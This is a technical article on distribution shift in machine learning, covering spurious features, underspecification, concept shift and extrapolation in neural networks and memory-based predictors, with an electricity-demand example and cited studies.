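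CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions, was far more accurate on several shifted versions of ImageNet than models with similar accuracy on the original usually are. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible reasons one at a time and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective as the main cause. Changing the source of the training images made a substantial difference. Language helped mainly because captions make it easy to collect varied images.

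This qualifies the common advice to train on more data. More images from the same source move a model along the line, while images from other sources can move it above the line, but only if they contain relevant variation. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife photographs but stayed on the ordinary line for satellite images. They suggest that the models learned from ImageNet to handle different camera angles, which helps with wildlife photographs but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. Fine-tuning can also remove the advantage. In an experiment in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022), pretrained models were above the line early in fine-tuning and returned to it by the end.

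### Equal scores, different results

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The shifted images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance with two classes, to 95 per cent on the new one. A developer could not have used the ordinary test score to tell which of these models would work at the new hospital.

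D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. Several different solutions do equally well on the training data and the test, and details such as the random starting weights decide which one the algorithm finds. The solutions use different features, but this doesn't affect their scores until the features no longer predict the same answers. Teney and colleagues cite a study that found the same problem with text. Copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random seeds, scored similarly on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another but very differently on a harder test built to expose shortcuts.

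A larger test set from the same distribution would not help, because it would only confirm more precisely that the predictors are equally accurate on that distribution. The developer needs other information, such as labelled cases from another hospital or knowledge of which features are reliable.

### When a feature reverses

Underspecification makes the ranking of predictors by past accuracy uninformative, and a feature that predicts the outcome in training but the opposite outcome after the shift can reverse the ranking. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to use the background. If later photographs show cows on beaches and camels in parks, the background indicates the wrong animal.

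Suppose the classifier adds two clues, the animal's shape with a weight of 1 and the background with a weight of w. In training, each clue has a mean of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The shift swaps the background's means. The accuracy is Φ((1 + w)/√(1 + w²)) before the shift and Φ((1 − w)/√(1 + w²)) after it.

| Weight on background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
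|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

Ordinary training moves the weight towards 1, the most accurate choice on the training distribution, because the background is informative there. But each step towards the best test score on that distribution makes the classifier less accurate after the shift.

Models can also differ in how well they recognise shapes. If a better network doubles the mean of the shape clue to 2 and uses a background weight of 0.5, its accuracy is 98.7 per cent before the shift and 91.0 per cent after. It is more accurate than every classifier in the table both before and after the shift, even though it relies on a misleading feature. So under the same shift, models with higher accuracy before the shift can have higher accuracy after it if the models differ in skill, but lower accuracy if they are equally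 skilled and differ in which clues they use. Whether a study finds accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on which models it compares.

Teney and colleagues found evidence on Camelyon17, a hospital dataset, that accuracy after a shift can fall as accuracy on past data rises. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data and looked at each network separately. In nearly all cases, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar ones rose, although the familiar accuracies varied little. The pattern became clearer when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relationships, to different extents, on four of five other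 datasets.

A feature can lower accuracy after a shift even if its correlation with the correct answer disappears rather than reverses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, when superficial features also predict the winner in training. The model was right 86.0 per cent of the time under training conditions and 71.0 per cent when those features carried no information. Adding pairs labelled as ties, which discouraged reliance on the features, lowered the first figure to 84.2 per cent and raised the second to 81.1. A developer who chose the original model for its 1.8-point lead under training conditions would therefore have chosen the one that was 10.1 points less accurate when the features carried no information.

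Accuracy suffers more when the shift reverses the link between a feature and the outcome. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial feature with an extremely strong link to the outcome, then reversed the link. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance. Methods designed to generalise across hospitals did better, but still much worse than an ordinary model trained without the feature.

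*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that mislabelled training examples and many irrelevant features can be enough to give a linear classifier a large error after a shift, even without a feature of this kind. This is plausible because a model can fit a wrong label only by using some detail of that example, and those details may add little error until their distribution changes.

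### How common reversals are

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that the straight lines are weak evidence that harmful reversals are rare, because the tests are flawed. It derives the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on an unstable feature, and finds that most leading benchmarks probably don't meet them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) likewise reports that benchmarks in which a non-causal correlation reverses do not have a strong positive line. A benchmark with a clean line is therefore a poor choice for testing robustness to such features. But the argument does not establish how often reversals occur in practice, and a benchmark with few of them may be a fair sample of ordinary shifts.

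Benchmark averages may also hide reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They then searched the shifted test data for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77 per cent).

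Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, because anyone who searches long enough can find a subset with the desired correlation. The inverse correlation also held when the two groups had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the most frequently misclassified images, so difficult images alone don't explain the inverse correlation. The subsets varied greatly in size, though. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, a clear inverse correlation appeared in only 6 per cent of the shifted data.

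Describing these subsets is harder. Patient records helped with the X-rays, where one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68 per cent of the subset and 61 per cent of the whole dataset. The difference is real but modest, and most of the datasets have no such records. The method is useful for auditing a benchmark, but a hospital could not use it to identify in advance the patients for whom a model with higher accuracy on past data performs worse.

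A developer who suspects a reversal can instead choose between models using examples that break the usual pattern, such as cows on sand, but these tend to be scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting a model's reliance on misleading features. In all but one of its datasets, the validation data contained only two examples of each rare combination. A model can get two examples right by luck, so the validation scores were much too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

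### When more data makes predictions worse

More training data usually improves accuracy on the old distribution. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, work out when it makes a model worse on the new one. They study ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The training outcomes follow y = β·x + noise, where x contains P features and β their true coefficients. From N examples, ridge regression finds the coefficients b that minimise

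(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + λ‖b‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the pull. After training, the true coefficients change from β to β̃, while the inputs keep the same distribution. This is a pure concept shift. Two numbers describe it: κ = ‖β̃‖/‖β‖, the relative size of the new coefficients, and cos θ, where θ is the angle between the old and new ones.

Take the case in which all features are independent with variance 1. With no data, the model predicts zero for every input. Its expected squared error, leaving aside the noise that no model could predict, is κ²‖β‖². With unlimited data, it learns β exactly, and its error is

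‖β − β̃‖² = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖².

Unlimited data is therefore better than none only if κ cos θ is above ½.

The main mathematical result covers the amounts of data in between, when N and P are both very large and λ has the best value for the old distribution. With independent features of equal variance, the formula simplifies to

R = [κ² + c(1 − 2κ cos θ)] ‖β‖²,

where c is the fraction of the old coefficients that the model has recovered on average. It rises from 0 to 1 as the number of examples per feature grows. If κ cos θ is above ½, every additional example helps; if it is below ½, every additional example hurts. At exactly ½, the error is the same with any amount of data. The researchers compare this sharp boundary to a phase transition in physics. Noise in the outcomes slows the rise of c but does not move the boundary.

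If a fraction q of the features keep their coefficients and the rest become irrelevant, κ cos θ equals q. As the data accumulate, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 times ‖β‖² if q is 0.8, but rises from 0.3 to 0.7 times ‖β‖² if q is 0.3. When the true coefficients rotate without changing length, the error ends lower than it started if the angle is less than 60 degrees and higher if it is more.

A shift can cause large errors even when the relationship learned from past data is still better than none. In the electricity example, heat pumps changed the slope of demand against temperature from −1 to −1.5. The old slope was closer to the new one than zero was, so a predictor that had learned it did better than one that ignored temperature, but its forecasts were still wrong by up to 10 gigawatts.

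If the features have different variances, the error after the shift can switch between falling and rising as training data accumulate. The model learns high-variance features first because they affect the outcomes more for a given coefficient. If the shift affects only low-variance features, more data can reduce the error at first, then increase it once the model starts to learn those features. If the shift affects only high-variance features, the error can rise early in training and then partly fall as more data are added.

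Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn also tested the theory on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it to infer a linear relation from examples in its input, then gave it examples of one relation and a question about another. Its errors closely matched the theory's predictions, and when the shift was strong, giving it more examples made its answers worse. In a second test, they trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits and clothing, then scrambled some features of the test images. When few features remained reliable, the classifiers trained on more images did worse.

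These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that more data raised accuracy on both sides of a shift, because the kinds of shift differ. A new camera or a later satellite image mostly preserves the link between an object's appearance and its name, so most of what a model learns is still useful. The theory applies exactly only to linear models with very many features and a single abrupt change, so there is no reason to expect the boundary of ½ to hold for a deep network. But it does disprove the general assumption that more old data never hurts.

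### Evidence from use

Studies of deployed models mostly measure how much accuracy falls, and seldom whether the ranking of several models stays the same. In the most quoted of these studies, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and examined how errors changed with the time since training. They reported degradation in 91 per cent of the pairings of a dataset with a type of model. This figure is not the share of deployed AI systems that fail, and it does not measure how much worse the predictions became.

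A well-known hospital example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 27,700 patients admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Some of the gap may be due to different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. Either way, a hospital that relied on the published figure would have expected more accurate predictions than it got. Epic has since revised the model.

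Biologists have made a similar complaint about image recognition. In 2026, University of Exeter researchers published *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* in *PLOS Biology*. One of them, Thomas O'Shea-Wheller, is quoted in Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, which draws on material from the university. He said that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate what a model can do, and that a model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other stock photographs but may not be able to find cats in the wild. His colleague Katie Murray added that a wildlife model can work badly even when its answers appear very certain.

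This criticism is compatible with accuracy on the line, because the best available model may still not be good enough. The line also fit less closely for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and only 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

O'Shea-Wheller advises testing each model in the specific situation where people will use it. The test need not be large. With 400 randomly chosen, labelled local images, the standard error for a model with 80 per cent accuracy is 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not to separate two models that differ by a point. Testing without labels is harder. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ODP-Bench* that methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data mostly work on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts.

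## What neural networks predict far from their training data

Two well-known results seem to conflict about what neural networks predict on inputs unlike their training examples. According to one, a network's confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves away from the training data. According to the other, predictions drift towards the best prediction that can be made without using the input, and confidence usually falls.

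### Straight lines beyond the data

A basic neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, some ReLU units output zero and the rest pass their number on. For all inputs that set the same units to zero, the network computes the same affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one affine function in each.

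The true law in the electricity example, demand = 50 − T + 2·max(0, T − 20), has this form, so a small ReLU network could represent it exactly. But the utility's records stop at 20 °C, and nothing in them would make training place a bend there. The network would most likely continue the straight line into the heatwave, as the utility's fit did. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) distinguish two requirements: the network must be able to represent the true function, and the training data must contain every bend in it.

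Because the number of regions is finite, a ReLU network's output must eventually become linear along any ray, but this does not say how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate for a two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained by gradient descent in tiny steps. Along any direction v from the origin,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞,

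where β_v is a fixed slope for that direction. The network's actual slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

Such networks can therefore extrapolate only functions that are nearly linear along rays from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did well on linear functions, but only if the training inputs covered all directions. Errors were much larger when the training data held one input variable constant or limited some variables to one sign. The need to cover all directions offers another explanation for the trouble with camels on sand in the earlier example. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from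 the training data, and the network's slope in those directions is partly arbitrary.

The error depends on the activation function. Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues the tangent at x = 3 predicts 6x − 9, which is 27 at x = 6 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing. When Rocha and colleagues used the sigmoid, which levels off in both directions, the predictions also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. The predictions of 14 of the 15 trained GELU networks grew in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction and flattens in the other, but these networks combined units that grow in opposite directions. At x = 200, one of them predicted about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

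### Why confidence can approach 100 per cent

A classifier turns its score f_k for each class k into a probability with the softmax function,

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σᵣ exp(f_r).

Only the differences between the scores matter. If they grow without limit, the highest-scoring class gets a probability close to 1.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, a neural network's confidence in some class tends to 1, under three conditions. The network must be piecewise affine up to the softmax, as it is with ReLU activations and a linear final layer. No two classes may have identical weights in any region where the network is affine. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Finally,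 inputs must be able to grow without limit.

The proof is short. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must end in one of them and stay there. In that last region, the score of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the class's weights and a_k is a constant. For almost every x, one class k* has a larger v_k·x than all the others, because their weights differ. Its probability is

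p_k* = 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(α(v_l − v_k*)·x + a_l − a_k*)),

with the sum over the other classes. Every (v_l − v_k*)·x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability tends to 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores at scale a is 0.4a + 0.2. The confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4a − 0.2)), which is 0.65 at a = 1, 0.985 at a = 10 and 0.9997 at a = 20. The confidence rises because the input's numbers get larger, even though the input is no more typical of the class. Temperature scaling only delays this. If the scores are divided by 2, the confidence still reaches 0.9997 at about a = 40.

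Hein and colleagues tested this on random noise images, scaling up each one until a network classified it with 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But when the researchers projected the enlarged noise back into the valid range, the networks still classified at least 98.7 per cent of the images with more than 95 per cent confidence.

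One remedy is to train the network to give every class the same probability on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on ordinary noise from 82.5 to 10 per cent without reducing accuracy. But average confidence was still 76 per cent on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, so the remedy is of limited use for unfamiliar photographs. The theorem still applies to the retrained network.

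Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a "none of these" class to the network itself. Its score depends on the squares of the final features, so it eventually outgrows the others. In the two-class example, suppose the losing class scores 0 and the extra class 0.01a². The extra class has the highest score only beyond about a = 40, and the network is almost certain of a wrong answer well before that point. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so the method also trains the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar images to catch nearer cases.

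### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something quite different for inputs made of many numbers, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

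f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

The best constant prediction is the single output, used for every input, that minimizes the average loss on the training data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in training, so ten equally common classes each get 10 per cent. With squared error, it is the average training outcome. For a network that predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, it is a wide distribution that reflects the mean and spread of all the training outcomes.

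The experiments used eight datasets, two with numerical outcomes (skin lesions and faces) and six with classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, living things | New subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS, non-living things | New subtypes of the same classes |
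| Skin-lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test examples coming from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Predictions were generally closer to the constant when the score was higher. This held for all three losses, and for both convolutional networks on images and a transformer on the reviews. Networks that predicted a normal distribution gave larger standard deviations on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect is not simply that all outputs shrink.

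As the paper acknowledges, a test set containing only one type of training example gets a high OOD score, even though the network may handle it well. The Amazon result calls for some caution because the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident on their errors anyway.

The researchers' explanation is that, during training, each layer's weight matrix comes to respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training examples lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the matrix passes on less of them. This reduction compounds from layer to layer. If each of four layers passed on half as much of an unfamiliar input as of a familiar one, a sixteenth as much would remain after the fourth. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for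 every input. To check what the biases produce alone, the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, and the output was close to the optimal constant.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified deep ReLU network. Training drives each layer towards a matrix that responds to a single direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. The final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the optimal constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

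Predictions did not always move toward the constant. When the researchers altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the features became larger than on normal digits and the predictions moved away from the constant. In the age-prediction task, blurring the faces had the expected effect, but speckled noise made the network predict higher ages, further from the constant. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

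Even when a network's confidence falls on unfamiliar data, it may remain high. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 test images, 80 per cent on house numbers and 74 per cent on classrooms. Its confidence on the unfamiliar images was closer to the constant prediction's 10 per cent, but still far above it.

### How both results can be true

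The two-class formula can produce both behaviours. The gap between the scores was 0.4a + 0.2, where 0.2 comes from the biases. As the input is enlarged, a grows and the confidence tends to 1. If the layers pass on less and less of an unfamiliar input, the effect is like shrinking a towards 0, which leaves a gap of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55, close to an even split. The first result concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the second concerns natural and artificial changes to inputs of limited size. The formula is a simplification, because a shift also changes the direction of the features.

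Limiting the size of the input does not by itself guarantee the safer behaviour. The projected noise images had valid pixel values, yet the networks still gave them high confidence, as they did the altered digits. The behaviour depends on how strongly the input activates the features that the network learned, and an unfamiliar input can activate them strongly by accident or because an attacker designed it to.

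Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results partly by noting that softmax probabilities are bounded, whereas a regression network's outputs can grow without limit. That explains why regression errors can be so much larger, but it does not settle the question for classifiers, because the theorem concerns the scores before the softmax. Their other suggestion, normalisation, is more helpful. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by ten barely changes the result. Rashid and colleagues point out that scores computed from normalised features stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not guarantee this, because after training it divides by a constant estimated from the training data.

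*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar result for regression with infinitely wide, fully connected networks. Without layer normalisation, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets. Adding one such layer anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every training set, though Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. They also trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on large ones. R² on the large proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, although the networks performed almost equally well on small proteins.

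If the recorded days are spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C, the utility's average demand is 40 gigawatts. A predictor that fell back on this average would be 5 gigawatts too low in the 35 °C heatwave, while the straight line would be 30 gigawatts too low. In the cold snap at −15 °C, the average would be 25 gigawatts too low, while the line would be exactly right. Rocha and colleagues argue that falling back on a constant can be the more dangerous error because a plausible number arouses less suspicion. In this example, someone would probably question the line's heatwave forecast of 15 gigawatts, which is half the lowest demand on record, but 40 gigawatts would look like normal demand.

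Neither result covers concept shifts such as the arrival of heat pumps, when the inputs stay familiar. They also don't establish what happens when familiar features appear in new combinations, such as a cow on a beach. The sand may activate the features for camels as strongly as before, in which case there is no reason to expect the prediction to drift towards a constant.

Results about the limit also leave a gap for moderate shifts, because they give little indication of how far an input must be from the training data for them to apply. For tabular foundation models, Nguyen and colleagues proved that their method of detecting harmful shift works if new rows are sufficiently unlike the labelled ones, but the proof's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The method often worked anyway, so the theorem cannot fully explain its success.

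### Choosing a cautious constant

If a network's predictions tend towards a known constant, its developer can choose the loss so that the constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where the system may classify an image or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. The network is trained with squared error to predict the reward for each action rather than the image's class, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

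With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class is right a tenth of the time. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The average reward for abstaining is 0, so a network that has fully reverted to the constant abstains. It can also abstain before it has fully reverted. Suppose it predicts a reward of 1 for the right class on a familiar image, and this prediction moves in a straight line towards −3.5 as the image becomes less familiar. The prediction drops below 0 once it has moved 22 per cent of the way. An ordinary classifier reverts to a probability of 10 per cent for each class and still names one of them, because abstaining was never the right label in training.

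On four datasets, the reward-predicting network and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the network did increasingly better than the classifier as the shift grew. It also came fairly close to a classifier with the ideal threshold for abstaining, which the researchers had calibrated on the shifted data. The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, however, because it had no threshold. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80 per cent, so the obvious alternative is a classifier that abstains below 80 per cent confidence. The comparison does not show how much better the new design is than that alternative, and the researchers do not claim that it beats the best existing methods.

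The design also depends on the mix of classes. If 95 per cent of a clinic's past patients were healthy, the constant for "healthy" would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. A network that reverted to it would classify every unfamiliar patient as healthy. To make abstaining the default, the clinic would have to set the penalty for a wrong answer above 19. It would also need another protection against inputs like the speckled faces, on which the network does not revert.

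### Transformers

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) reports a third behaviour in small transformers trained to infer a function g from examples in the input. Each input listed pairs of x and g(x) followed by a new x, and the model had to predict g(x) for the new x. In training, the functions were polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. The researchers then tested the models on a wider range of coefficients. The examples still determined the answer exactly, and ordinary polynomial regression still found it.

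The table gives the transformer's mean squared error for straight lines. For comparison, a predictor that always answers zero has an expected error of 4σ²/9 when the coefficients range from −σ to σ.

| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 44 |

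Naim and colleagues call this a cliff. Doubling the range multiplied the error by more than 4,000, but because the error had been close to zero, it was still about 2 per cent of the error from always answering zero. At ten times the range, it was about 60 per cent. A kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, had an error of 0.0023 at ten times the range when given the same examples and a polynomial kernel.

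The transformer's predictions rose with the true values within a range and stayed at a fixed maximum or minimum outside it. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had reported such limits, at about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one, and conjectured that they are the most extreme values seen in training. The models therefore did not revert to the optimal constant, which would be zero here because positive and negative outcomes are equally common in training.

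Naim and colleagues attribute the limit to the normalisation just before the output. It confines the final features to a bounded set, so a continuous function of them is also bounded. Normalisation inside the transformer is not enough, because each block adds its result to a running total that bypasses the normalisation, and a very large input can still be very large at the end. This is compatible with the proof that a fully connected network needs only one normalisation layer, placed anywhere, since such a network has no bypass.

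A transformer trained from scratch without the final normalisation, and so without the limit it imposes, was accurate on the original range, but its error still rose sharply on wider ones. The researchers attribute this partly to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Under the shift, attention could concentrate on a few of the examples, leaving the model with too little information to infer the new function.

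## Memory-based and parametric predictors compared

The small transformers described above could not give an answer outside a fixed range. Most memory-based predictors have a similar limit because they average stored outcomes. This limit keeps their predictions realistic on unfamiliar inputs, but it also stops them from continuing a trend.

### Nearest neighbours, kernel averages and Gaussian processes

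Suppose the memory holds n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The k-nearest-neighbour method finds the k stored inputs closest to a new input x and averages their outcomes:

ŷ(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest examples.

As an input x moves away from the training data in a straight line, its k nearest examples eventually stop changing, so the k-nearest-neighbor prediction becomes constant. If a utility used this method to predict demand from temperature, its prediction for a day hotter than any in its records would be the average demand on the k hottest recorded days.

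A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each class a probability equal to its share of the k nearest examples, however far away those examples are. If all k belong to one class, that class gets a probability of 100 per cent. The classifier can therefore be as overconfident as a ReLU network on inputs far from the training data.

Kernel averaging uses every stored example but gives more weight to similar ones:

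ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K measures similarity, and its shape determines the prediction far from the data. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), falls so quickly with distance that the nearest example gets almost all the weight, and the prediction approaches that example's outcome. With a kernel that falls slowly, such as 1/(1 + ‖x − xᵢ‖²), the weights become nearly equal and the prediction approaches the average of all stored outcomes. With a kernel that is exactly zero beyond some distance, the prediction is undefined (0/0) when every stored example is farther away than that.

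With either method, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the prediction always lies between the lowest and highest stored outcomes.

Gaussian-process regression starts from an assumption about the unknown function. Before seeing any data, it expects the value m at every input, and a kernel K specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Let C be the matrix of kernel values between the stored inputs, c(x) the vector of kernel values between x and the stored inputs, and σ² the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The prediction is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

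μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m),

v(x) = K(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

If the kernel falls to zero with distance, then far from the data c(x) approaches zero, the mean returns to m, and the variance rises to K(x, x), its value before any data arrived. So with this method, unlike the other two, the predicted uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the data.

Some kernels don't fall with distance. With K(x, x′) = a + b·x·x′, a Gaussian process predicts a straight line, much like the utility's fitted model, and its variance keeps growing. Whether a predictor that stores examples levels off therefore depends on its measure of similarity. This is why, in the transformer experiments, a kernel method extrapolated polynomials almost perfectly when the researchers gave it a polynomial kernel.

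### The electricity example with a memory

Suppose the utility's records contain one day for every whole degree from 0 to 20 °C, all with a demand of 50 − T. The table compares its straight line with four memory-based predictors. The kernel average uses a Gaussian kernel with h = 5. The Gaussian process uses m = 40, K(x, x′) = 36·exp(−|x − x′|/10) and no noise. For a day outside the recorded range, its formulas then reduce to

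μ = 40 + exp(−d/10)·(y₀ − 40),  v = 36·(1 − exp(−d/5)),

where d is the distance to the nearest recorded day and y₀ is the demand on that day. Each cell gives the prediction in gigawatts, followed by the error.

| Predictor | Heatwave, 35 °C (true demand 45) | Cold snap, −15 °C (true demand 65) | Heat pumps, 10 °C (true demand 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15, error 30 | 65, error 0 | 40, error 5 |
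| Nearest day | 30, error 15 | 50, error 15 | 40, error 5 |
| Five nearest days | 32, error 13 | 48, error 17 | 40, error 5 |
| Kernel average | 31, error 14 | 49, error 16 | 40, error 5 |
| Gaussian process | 38, error 7 | 42, error 23 | 40, error 5 |

The line and the nearest-day predictor have the same average error over the heatwave and the cold snap, 15 gigawatts. But all of the line's error comes from the heatwave, and it grows faster as the temperature rises. At 50 °C, the line would predict zero demand and the nearest-day predictor would predict 30 gigawatts, when the true figure is 60. A utility that cannot tell whether its trend will continue might prefer the nearest-day predictor because its worst error is smaller. If the trend does continue, as it does below freezing, the line is more accurate.

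The Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 5.8 gigawatts in both events, compared with zero on a recorded day. The increase is a useful warning, but it understates the cold-snap error of 23 gigawatts, which is almost four standard deviations. The standard deviation can't rise above the 6 gigawatts that the utility chose at the start, however far the temperature moves from the records.

With the heat pumps, all five predictors make the same error. The records include a day at exactly 10 °C, so the distance to the nearest example and the Gaussian process's standard deviation are both zero, and neither indicates the error. Distance to the stored examples is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot show whether a stored answer is out of date.

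### Replacing what is stored

A memory-based predictor can be easier to correct than a parametric one. On the first 10 °C day after the change, the utility records demand of 45 gigawatts. If it replaces the old record with this one, the nearest-day predictor will be right the next time it is 10 °C, without any retraining. If the utility keeps both records and averages them, the prediction is 42.5 gigawatts, which removes only half the error. So someone has to decide which records the change has made obsolete.

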